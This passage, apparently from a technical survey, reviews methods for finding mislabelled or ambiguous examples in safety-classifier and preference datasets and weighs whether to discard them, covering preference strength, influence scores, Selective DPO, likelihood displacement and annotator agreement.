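Suppose a safety classifier gives texts labelled harmful an average probability of 0.7 of being harmful, and texts labelled harmless an average probability of 0.9 of being harmless. The method uses these averages as thresholds. It flags a text labelled harmless that scores 0.8 for harmful, because 0.8 is above 0.7. A text labelled harmful that scores 0.85 for harmless is not flagged, because 0.85 is below 0.9. Separate thresholds prevent the method from flagging a whole class merely because the model is less sure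 about it. The method produces a list of suspected label errors, and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used human reviewers to check them.

Confident learning assumes that each example has one true class and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on that class. Neither assumption holds for safety data. Some texts have no label that careful annotators would agree on, and annotators are more likely to mislabel a museum text about crossbows than a cake recipe, though both are harmless. The method also fits preference pairs poorly, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, which leaves no natural classes whose error rates it could estimate.

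### Preference strength

For preference pairs, the margin can play the role of confidence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, a report from Fudan University, tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless chatbots. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They held out a tenth of the pairs and trained ten reward models on the rest, changing only the order of the data. A pair's *preference strength* is its margin averaged over the ten models:

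$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x,y_w) - r_m(x,y_l)\big)$$

About 25% of the training pairs had negative strength, meaning that the models, on average, scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite preference. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, reports about 15% for a summarization dataset.

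In one pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response was "That's a tough one", while the rejected one gave a paragraph of sensible advice. The preference strength was −5.86. In a second pair, with a strength of 0.0027, a user wanted a running routine and both responses only asked what kind. In a third, with a strength of 9.16, the chosen response refused to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one supplied an address. The ten models' scores varied least on the running pair, with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.75 for the test pair and 0.99 for the address pair. Across the dataset, the spread was also largest at both extremes, so disagreement between models is a poor sign of ambiguity here.

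To check the scores, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the held-out pairs and sorted them by score into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded choice on 16.4% of the lowest-scoring group, 54.4% of the group nearest zero and 95.6% of the highest-scoring group. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with people 91% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (93%). A strongly negative score is therefore good evidence against the recorded choice. But the 16.4% applies only to the 500 most negative pairs, and many other negative pairs score much closer to zero, where the evidence is weaker.

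A strength near zero usually means that the two responses are about equally good, not that people disagree about them. On the most divided pairs in MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues' majority-label reward model gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 0.82 of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.5. Many deeply divided pairs would therefore have strengths well away from zero and look either correctly labelled or mislabelled, depending on which response the majority chose.

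### What the three bands did in training

Wang and colleagues then split the training pairs into ten equal bands by strength and trained a new reward model on each band alone. They also tried three treatments: flipping, soft labels and an adaptive margin. Their soft labels, in the form called label smoothing, replace the loss on a pair with

$$-\big[(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

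where $m$ is the pair's margin and $\alpha$ is the probability given to the rejected response. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 1-\alpha$, so training stops widening the margin at 2.9 if $\alpha$ is 0.05 and at 1.4 if it is 0.2. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 amounts to flipping.

An adaptive margin requires a wider reward gap on stronger pairs. The natural form of this loss is $-\log\sigma(m - \hat\mu)$, where $m$ is the gap and $\hat\mu$ is the pair's strength. (Both papers print $\hat\mu$ outside the logarithm, presumably by mistake, since it would then be a constant and have no effect on training.) When the gap is 3, a pair with a strength of 3 has a gradient weight of 0.5, compared with 0.05 without the adaptive margin. When the gap is 0, the weight of a pair with a strength of −2 falls from 0.5 to 0.12, although the pair still pushes the model towards the recorded winner.

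| Band, from weakest to strongest | Reward model trained on the band alone | Effect of the treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20%, strength below 0 | Worse than guessing on held-out pairs | Flipping brought accuracy close to that of normal data. On the flipped lowest tenth, soft labels and an adaptive margin together did better than either alone |
| 20% to 40%, strength near 0 | About 50% accurate, the same as guessing | In the upper half of this band, an adaptive margin helped slightly and soft labels did almost nothing |
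| Highest 10% | Accurate, but not the best band; training loss fell fast while held-out loss rose | An adaptive margin alone helped a little, soft labels helped more, and the two together worked best |

The bands between 40% and 90% gave good accuracy without treatment. The pairs in the strongest band are so easy that the model can fit them using surface patterns. Soft labels help there because they slow this down, not because the labels are in doubt. In the middle band, the recorded winner is close to random, so softening the label preserves little information.

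The result for the lowest band is weaker evidence of mislabelling than it appears. Accuracy here means agreement with other recorded choices from the same dataset, and the team selected this band because it contradicts the pattern in most of those choices. A model trained only on the exceptions will learn the opposite pattern and score below chance, whether the exceptions are mistakes or sincere choices by people with unusual tastes. Flipping the labels would raise the score in either case. GPT-4's judgements are better evidence that many of these labels are wrong, though they may also reflect the majority's tastes.

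Flipping the labels of the weakest tenth of the whole dataset made training more stable, and so did softening them. Without either change, accuracy on held-out pairs peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell. The team also used the reward models to train language models, and had GPT-4 compare the language models' answers with those of a model trained in the ordinary way. The table gives the wins and losses reported in the follow-up, on 100 prompts per column (the rest were ties).

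| Treatment of the reward model's data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22 to 6 | 21 to 21 | 65 to 25 |
| Flipping the weakest pairs | 66 to 10 | 20 to 20 | 53 to 42 |
| Flipping and adaptive margin | 59 to 6 | 28 to 16 | 67 to 25 |
| Soft labels and adaptive margin | 69 to 7 | 24 to 16 | 64 to 28 |

Flipping labels had a large effect on harmlessness and none on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the data on harmful prompts contained more noise, and that the two goals may conflict in training. This conflict could also explain some of the negative preference strength. HH-RLHF mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, so a cautious answer can rightly win in the harmlessness data and lose in the helpfulness data. A reward model trained on both would score some correctly labelled comparisons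 as errors, and flipping them would strengthen whichever goal already dominated. With only 100 prompts, a result like 24 to 16 could also be due to chance.

The soft labels in the last row of the follow-up are computed directly from preference strength, with $\sigma(\hat\mu)$ as the target for the chosen response. This gives 0.003 for the pair about studying, which almost reverses the label, and 0.50 for the pair about running, which makes it a tie. The method needs no cut-off between "wrong" and "ambiguous", but it relies entirely on the ensemble. All ten models start from the same 7-billion-parameter model and are trained on the same pairs, so averaging removes the effects of data order but not any bias they share. Later methods use committees of reward models to choose pairs for relabelling, or take the margin from the language model being trained.

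### Scoring examples by influence

Influence scores measure whether training on an example helps a model on other examples that the developer trusts. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) used them to clean data for a safety classifier that sorts videos into six harmful categories and a safe one. The data came from SafeWatch, a dataset of two million videos labelled mostly by automated systems. About 6% of it is public. The team found clear errors, including a video labelled safe that contained unverified medical claims.

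Their score comes from an approximation called TracIn. A small training step on example $i$ moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, $\nabla_\theta \ell_i$. With a step size of $\eta$, the loss on a trusted example $j$ changes by roughly $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell_j$. The influence of $i$ on $j$ is therefore

$$\mathcal{I}(i,j) = \nabla_\theta \ell_i \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell_j$$

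The value is positive if training on $i$ lowers the loss on $j$, and negative if it raises the loss. To keep the computation manageable, the team used only the last-layer gradients of a model they had already trained on SafeWatch. They dropped a training video if its average influence was zero or negative on validation videos of the same category, or negative on the whole validation set.

This rule removed about 60% of the public videos and left 48,337. The share removed ranged from 26.8% of videos labelled as illegal activity to 79.7% of those labelled violent. On 535 AI-generated test videos, average accuracy across categories was 76.7% after training on the filtered data, 73.9% after training on all of it, and 73.0% after training on a random sample with the same size and mix of categories as the filtered data. The random sample did almost as well as the full data, which means that much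 of SafeWatch was redundant. The filter's 3.7-point lead over the random sample is therefore a better measure of its effect than its lead over the full data.

The filter measures how useful a video is for a particular validation set, not whether its label is correct. SafeLens's validation set has 644 videos, 73 of them violent and 30 showing illegal activity. A correctly labelled violent video that looks nothing like those 73 could easily get a negative score. Borderline videos also risk a negative score, since their gradients may favour one category and harm another. Two graduate students checked 100 of the retained videos and agreed closely with the recorded labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.87 and 0.86), so the labels the filter kept were mostly correct. That check cannot show how many correct labels the filter removed, and Nahin and colleagues concede that it may have discarded some.

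### Why low confidence catches contested examples

Removing low-confidence examples would be safe if low confidence came only from errors. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, tested whether it does on three datasets of social media posts labelled for offensive or hateful content. They trained an ordinary classifier on one combined label per post and computed its confidence as in *Dataset Cartography*. They then compared that confidence with the share of annotators who had chosen the majority label, which the classifier was not trained on.

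| Dataset | Posts | Labels per post | Correlation between confidence and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Domain Agreement | 10,440 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 45,318 | 3.2 on average | 0.37 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,565 | 2.3 on average | 0.45 |

The classifier was less confident on posts where annotators disagreed more. The correlations are moderate, with agreement accounting for between 14% and 20% of the variation in confidence. The true link is probably stronger, because each post had so few votes that measured agreement is only a rough estimate.

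The loss function explains the link. Suppose majority votes have marked 60 of 100 similar, divisive posts harmful and the other 40 harmless. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, it minimizes its loss by giving every post a 0.6 probability of being harmful. Its confidence in the recorded label is then 0.6 for the posts marked harmful and 0.4 for those marked harmless. A cake recipe marked harmful by mistake might get 0.05. A filter that removes everything below 0.5 catches the recipe, but it also removes all 40 divisive posts marked harmless. Only the 60 marked harmful remain, so a classifier trained on the filtered data can learn to treat all such posts as harmful, even though the original labels were closely split.

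A lower cut-off, such as 0.1, would still flag the recipe but not these posts. It would also miss errors on less obvious texts, which annotators are more likely to mislabel.

Anand and colleagues argue that low-confidence posts remain usable if the model is given information about who labelled them. They trained a second model, DisCo, to predict each annotator's label separately. Over all posts, DisCo was less confident about minority votes than majority votes. But it was more confident about minority votes on posts where the ordinary classifier's confidence in the majority label had been below 0.5, which they take as a sign that DisCo learns from opinions that majority voting discards. Part of this reversal follows from how they chose the posts. When there are only two labels, confidence below 0.5 in the majority label means that the classifier favoured the minority label based on the text,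 and a second model given the same text will tend to favour it too. In some of these cases the majority may have been wrong.

These results appear to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose reward models were about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones, but the two studies measured different things. Zhang's team measured the probability of whichever response the model scored higher, while Anand's measured the probability of the *recorded* label, which is low when the model confidently scores the other response higher. The kinds of disagreement also differ. A toxicity classifier is trained on many similar posts with conflicting labels, whereas a reward model can learn that longer answers usually win and apply this confidently to a pair on which readers are split.

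### Telling ambiguity from error

Every signal flags both ambiguous and mislabelled examples, so it is safer to use the signals to choose examples for human review than to choose examples to delete. Developers should also send back a random sample of unflagged examples, because otherwise nobody will notice the errors that annotators and models share.

The cheapest way to check for a mislabelled example is to have the same annotator label it again. Someone who misclicks on 5% of clear examples will misclick twice on the same one only about once in 400 times, if the slips are independent. An annotator with a firm minority opinion will usually repeat their label, but so will one who has misread the guidelines, so a repeated label is not always a considered one. Labels can also change for reasons other than correcting a mistake. Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*,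 note that fatigue and changing opinions both distort labels over time. Annotators waver especially often on preference pairs, so one reversal there is weak evidence of a mistake.

More annotators help to distinguish one person's mistake from real disagreement. Suppose three people have split two to one on a text, and the developer asks seven more. If the text is clear and people make mistakes 5% of the time, the chance that at most one of the seven will dissent is 96%. If the text divides people evenly, the chance is only 6%, and if it divides them 60 to 40, the chance is 16%. Saravanan and colleagues showed that extra votes are much less useful for finding out whether people waver or hold firm opinions. Extra votes also cannot expose a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

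Discussion can expose such mistakes if at least one person has noticed them. An annotator who missed a false statement will usually change their vote once somebody points it out, and a dispute over an unclear rule will show the developer which rule to rewrite. If both sides understand each other's reasons and still disagree, the example is probably ambiguous. The developer should record the votes before and after the discussion and the reason for each change, since annotators may also change their votes because a colleague is more senior or more persistent. Reviewing written explanations anonymously, as in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, avoids most of that pressure, but annotators can't ask each other questions.

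## Discarding ambiguous preference pairs

The simplest way to handle an ambiguous pair is to discard it, and large developers do this routinely. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators rated each chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the rejected one. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its reward model and ran DPO only on pairs with the top two ratings, and discarded pairs with similar responses.

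Nvidia's rule depends on how far annotators disagreed, whereas Meta's depends on how strongly an annotator preferred the winner. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had three people score each response for helpfulness and brought in two more if the scores differed by more than two points. They kept the three closest scores, as they later did for HelpSteer3-Preference, and dropped the pair if those still spanned more than two points for either response. This removed about 10% of the data. Together, all the quality checks excluded about half of the annotations from the published dataset. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79 at the end, partly because they had dropped the widest disagreements.

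This rule keeps many pairs that annotators disagree on, because it is applied to each response separately. Suppose three annotators give response A scores of 3, 2 and 2, and response B scores of 2, 3 and 4. Neither set of scores spans more than two points, so the rule keeps the pair, even though the first annotator prefers A and the third strongly prefers B. Zhang and colleagues classified 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs as diverging, more than twice the share that the rule removes.

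When a language model scores the responses, developers can discard pairs whose scores are too close. For the Japanese model LLM-jp-4, the developers sampled four responses to each prompt, had another model score them, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), they kept a helpfulness pair only if the scores differed by at least 2 and the better response scored above 6. For safety pairs, they required a gap of only at least 1 and a better score above 3. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Researchers who reuse published datasets often remove ties. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), removing ties reduces the HelpSteer3 training set from 38,459 pairs to 36,299.

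### Dropping pairs that are too hard for the model

Gao and colleagues make the most detailed case for discarding pairs. They drop those that are too difficult for the particular model being trained, regardless of how annotators judged them.

The finding that models learn pairs in a stable order is based on 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by a language model. These pairs were followed through 40 training runs, ten for each of four models. The margin that defines the learned step was set at 0.4.

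For whole datasets, they used validation loss, which takes less compute to obtain than the learned step. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, and a margin of −2 gives 2.13. Any loss above 0.69, the value at a margin of 0, means the model orders the pair against its label. Rankings by validation loss and by learned step correlated at 0.92 to 0.93.

Gao and colleagues then trained models on pairs sorted from easiest to hardest. For all four models and both datasets, performance rose at first, then fell once training reached the hard pairs. Training on only the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as the sorted version, so the benefit came mainly from leaving the hard pairs out. As described earlier, flipping the hardest 40% did not prevent the decline. Neither did changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into each batch so that training still included easy ones.

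The resulting method, Selective DPO, has four steps:

1. Split the pairs at random into two halves and train a reference model on each half with ordinary DPO.
2. Compute each reference model's loss on the half it has not seen.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, so that six reference models give every pair three losses, and average the three.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss (the easiest 50% for UltraFeedback) and train the final model on them from easiest to hardest.

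Training all six reference models takes about as much training as three passes over the full dataset. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judge compares answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The figures in brackets are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. SimPO and WPO are variants of DPO that keep all the data but change the loss or how pairs are weighted.

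| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 12.5% (15.1%) | 15.5% (18.2%) |
| SimPO | 20.8% (21.5%) | 20.3% (22.0%) |
| WPO | 23.7% (24.4%) | 22.2% (23.1%) |
| Selective DPO | 28.9% (27.1%) | 25.3% (24.9%) |

Selective DPO scored 16.4 points higher than ordinary DPO with Mistral and 9.8 points higher with Llama. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers, and with length control the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points. Selective DPO's lead over WPO was much smaller, about 2 to 5 points.

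A later comparison adds to the concern that Selective DPO's gains may come from longer responses. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 as the judge. With Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% under ordinary DPO to 30.4% under Selective DPO, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. With a version of Llama already trained for chat, Selective DPO won only 1.1% of comparisons, against 20.3% for ordinary DPO. A drop that large may come from poorly chosen training settings, but it does suggest that the method is hard to transfer.

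How much data to discard also depends on the model. Gao and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model on a cleaner dataset of 7,000 pairs, again from easy to hard. The 3-billion-parameter model performed best after 64% of the pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model after 81%. They conclude that the hardest pairs require distinctions that small models can't yet make. Larger models might also cope better with wrong labels, which would also make their performance peak later. In both cases, a filter tuned for a small model will remove pairs that a larger one could use. When Gao and colleagues used 3-billion-parameter reference models to rank the training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model, the larger model did slightly worse than with its own ranking.

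*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends this point to filters in general. Many selection methods treat quality as a property of the pair alone and don't account for the model, the training settings or the loss.

### Keeping large and consistent preferences

Another argument for discarding is statistical. Let $p$ be the share of people who would choose the recorded winner. On a pair with margin $m$, a hard label pushes the margin up with strength $1-\sigma(m)$. A loss that matched the population would push with strength $p-\sigma(m)$, so the hard label overstates the push by $1-p$. This is 0.4 for the six-to-four landlord question and 0.05 when 95% of people agree. Discarding close pairs removes the largest overstatements.

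Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, make a similar argument about the size of the loss. They derive the mean squared error between the usual loss and the population's as

$$\text{MSE} = \big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (\mathbb{E}[p]-1)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}[m^2]$$

and conclude that the best training pairs have preferences that are strong (a high average $p$) and similar in strength (a low variance). But the formula holds only if $p$ and $m$ are unrelated, and they go on to estimate $p$ as $\sigma(m)$. With that estimate, the squared error on a single pair is $(1-p)^2m^2$, which is 0 for a margin of 0 and largest for a margin of about 1.3. The formula therefore doesn't show that near-ties do the most damage. It also assumes that the recorded winner is always the more popular response, which is closer to a majority vote than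 to one person's choice. If each label is a single vote, the errors in the two directions cancel on average.

Their experiments are better evidence. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and ranked the pairs by the absolute difference between the rewards it gave the two responses. They then trained new reward models on the 40% to 100% of pairs with the largest differences, and used those models to train language models. GPT-4 compared the language models' answers with the chosen responses in the test set. The table gives the win rates for the best share of data in each case.

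| Model and method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-difference subset | Share kept in the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The filtered data beat the full data by 5 to 11 points. Choosing the best of several shares of the data to keep, based on the same test prompts, inflates this gain somewhat, though the random subsets had the same advantage. Lin and colleagues found that results generally worsened when they kept less than about half of the data, and they suggest that the reward model then learns an oversimplified preference.

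Filtering barely changed how often the reward models agreed with held-out labels, but it raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy. This is the average of $\sigma(m)$, the probability the model gives to the recorded choice, over the test pairs. It rises whenever a model becomes more confident without making more mistakes. It does not measure whether the model's probabilities match observed frequencies.

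A developer who generates responses can choose the score gap within each pair in advance instead of discarding pairs afterwards. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. They built pairs from responses at set distances from the average score and trained a separate model on each of 21 combinations. When the preferred response was two standard deviations above the average and the rejected response was one above, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.6%. Moving the rejected response down to the average raised this to 47.8%, and moving it to two standard deviations below raised it only slightly more, to 48.2%. Pairing the highest-scoring of the 200 responses with the lowest-scoring gave only 43.1%, perhaps because the model could tell them apart too easily. LLM-jp-4's pairs of highest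 and lowest responses are less extreme, because the lowest of four samples is usually only about one standard deviation below the average.

### Likelihood displacement

Training on pairs of similar responses with DPO can harm a model by making both responses less likely. The loss depends only on the chosen response's advantage over the rejected one, so it can fall even when both probabilities drop. Suppose a model starts by giving each of two short answers a probability of 30%, and after training gives the chosen one 15% and the rejected one 3%. The loss falls because the chosen answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one. But the probability of all other answers has risen from 40% to 82%, and nothing in the pair determines what those answers are.

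Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They produced it by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

The cause lies in how a language model chooses words. The last layer stores a vector $W_z$ for each word $z$, and a word scores highly if its vector points the same way as the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves that state in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. The log-probability of any other word $z$ then changes in proportion to

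$$W_z \cdot \big(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\big)$$

plus an amount that is the same for every word.

Suppose the vectors have one dimension, running from negative to positive meaning, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state by −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. Each word's score changes by its position times 0.5, which is −0.75 for "Never", −0.5 for "No" and +0.5 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both, because the subtraction cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share and leaves a difference that points towards "Yes".

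Longer responses add a second source of similarity, which Razin and colleagues measure with the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the vector that represents the model's internal state after it has read the prompt and part of a response. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

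$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The score is 0 if the two sums are identical and strongly negative if they are unrelated. A long rejected response tends to raise the score, so Razin and colleagues filtered with a version that corrects for length.

The CHES score was tested by running DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of characters that differ between the two responses barely predicted these changes.

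The effect matters most for refusals. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and refusals were preferred over compliance. Since the models already refused most of the time, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and a small reward model chose the preferred response in those pairs. DPO on the full set of pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

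Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores prevented the drop. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to score lowest, so the filter mostly kept pairs that contrast refusing with complying. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Meta used such a term, with a weight of 0.2, when training Llama 3, partly to stop the chosen responses from becoming less likely.

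CHES does not measure annotator disagreement. Annotators may all prefer a polite refusal to a rude one, yet the pair could score high because both responses are refusals. A pair that sets a refusal against a compliant answer may split annotators evenly and still score low. There is good reason to filter out high-scoring pairs, since they are risky for DPO, but disputed pairs may remain. In general chat training, the displaced probability often goes to other good answers, and Razin and colleagues accept that the displacement may then need no correction.

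### What a mix of agreement adds

The best-known evidence against discarding comes from comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Gooding and Mansoor took comparisons that at least two people had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One contained the pairs with the highest agreement, one contained those with the lowest, a mixed set followed the spread of agreement in the original data, and the last was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other comparisons. The mixed set produced the most accurate model and the low-agreement set by far the least accurate.

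The reward models then scored news summaries that experts had rated for quality. The table shows Kendall rank correlations between the models' scores and the experts' ratings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
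| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The mixed set did best on coherence and relevance, which are hard to judge, while the high-agreement set did best on factual consistency. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that reward models learn superficial features from pairs with an obvious winner. When they used the reward models to train a small summarizer, the mixed set gave the best scores for overlap with human-written summaries. The low-agreement set gave the worst, and the high-agreement set gave no improvement on two of the three overlap measures.

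These correlations are less precise than they look. Gooding and Mansoor report that the random sample and the mixed set had a similar spread of agreement, but their correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35, respectively. Differences of this size can apparently depend on which 2,000 pairs are in a set. The poor result for low agreement is more reliable because it recurs in nearly every test.

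All four sets were also the same size, whereas a developer who discards pairs ends up with less data. The experiment compares ways to choose 2,000 pairs, but does not test whether adding 500 disputed pairs to 2,000 clear ones would improve the results.

### How far the findings conflict

Several teams got poor results when they trained *only* on pairs that were close by annotators' votes, ratings or preference strength. Gooding and Mansoor got them with a low-agreement set, and the Fudan group got near-random accuracy from pairs with a preference strength near zero. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by the gap between the two responses' ratings, and the set with the smallest gaps did worst. Gooding and Mansoor, like Lin and colleagues, also found that keeping only the clearest pairs did worse than keeping a broader selection. Much of the apparent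 conflict between studies is therefore about how much to discard.

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend keeping the hard pairs, which conflicts more sharply with discarding ambiguous ones. They took a language model that others had trained with DPO, computed its margin on every pair, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. The table compares length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on these pairs and on randomly selected ones.

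| Dataset | All pairs | Random tenth | Tenth with smallest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

A random tenth came within about a point of the full data and beat it on Skywork, so most of these pairs were redundant. The hard tenth beat the random tenth by only about one point. With 805 prompts, any one of these differences could be chance, but all four favor the hard tenth. For reward models, the hard tenth beat the random tenth on all four datasets but beat the full data on only one. On Skywork, it cut accuracy on reasoning questions from 83.5% to 61.4%.

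Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with small margins are valuable because they produce large gradients. But a gradient's size only shows how much a pair will change the model, and mislabelled pairs produce the largest gradients. Their margins also come from the outside model rather than the model about to be trained. DPO starts that model from the reference model, so every pair begins with a margin of 0 and therefore the same weight.

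They report that their method outperforms Selective DPO. But they describe Selective DPO as using policy margins and reward-model uncertainty, while Gao and colleagues' paper uses validation loss. They also keep 10% of the data instead of the half that Gao and colleagues keep. Because of these differences, the comparison is weak evidence against Selective DPO.

The studies also treat one kind of pair in opposite ways: the pair that a trained model confidently orders against its label.

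| Study | Basis for selection | Pair that a model confidently orders against its label |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Low loss on held-out pairs | Among the first to go |
| Lin and colleagues | Large difference in reward, in either direction | Kept |
| Qi and colleagues | Small or negative margin | Among the first chosen |
| Gooding and Mansoor | Annotators' votes | Depends on the votes |

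The Fudan group's results suggest that such pairs include many plain errors. Others are sincere minority preferences or hard cases that the model gets wrong. How well each rule works must depend partly on how common each kind is in a dataset, which none of the four studies measured. Keeping hard pairs should be safer when the data has been carefully cleaned. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that hard pairs did less damage in the 7,000-pair dataset than in UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors.

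Whether to discard similar pairs also depends on the training method. Likelihood displacement is a problem for DPO and related losses because they change the probabilities of whole responses. A reward model only assigns scores, so training it on two similar responses can't shift probability to a harmful third one. A developer could reasonably drop similar pairs from DPO and keep them for the reward model, though Meta applied the same cut to both.

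The evaluations also favour discarding, because AlpacaEval 2 and the GPT-4 comparisons use a single judge to pick a winner. Zhang and colleagues found that such judges pick a winner about as often when people are divided as when they agree. If discarding disputed pairs makes a model better for the majority and worse for everyone else, these benchmarks will record an improvement.

### What a discarded pair could have taught

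A pair can be useless as a comparison and still contain two good answers. Pang and colleagues made use of this in a method called MixDPO. They ran DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs with larger rating gaps. For the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps, they trained the model simply to reproduce the chosen response, by minimizing

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta\big(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t}\big)$$

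where $T$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the chosen response and $y_{w,t}$ is the $t$-th of them. The rejected response does not appear in this loss, so training can't push the chosen response down along with it.

With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all pairs. Pang and colleagues also compared it directly with discarding the close pairs. After the same DPO stage, training on the chosen responses from those pairs gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than stopping there, and only a slightly lower raw win rate. However, the same MixDPO model scored lower than ordinary DPO on the Arena-Hard benchmark. When Pang and colleagues moved about half of the pairs to the second loss, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training. MixDPO also does not use the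 information that the two responses were nearly equal, which soft labels and losses for ties are designed to use.

Disputed pairs also tend to involve certain issues. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, annotators disagreed most often about length and format, and in MultiPref they also often disagreed about refusals. Removing disputed pairs leaves relatively few examples of requests where people differ over whether the model should help. The reward model will then have to extrapolate from clear-cut cases when it scores responses to such requests.

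Meta ran into a similar problem when filtering supervised training data for code. It initially kept only responses that earlier versions of Llama 3 rated as perfect for both correctness and style. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed too many challenging prompts. Meta then had the responses to some of the hardest prompts revised until they passed. Annotators could save close pairs in Llama 3's preference data in a similar way, by editing the winning response to improve it. This gave Meta a third response that ranked above both originals.

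## Discarding contested examples from harmful-content data

A safety classifier has to allow or block every text it receives, including the kinds its annotators disagreed about. Discarding contested texts from the training data, as developers do with close preference pairs, therefore removes examples of the decisions that are hardest to get right.

### What a unanimity filter removes

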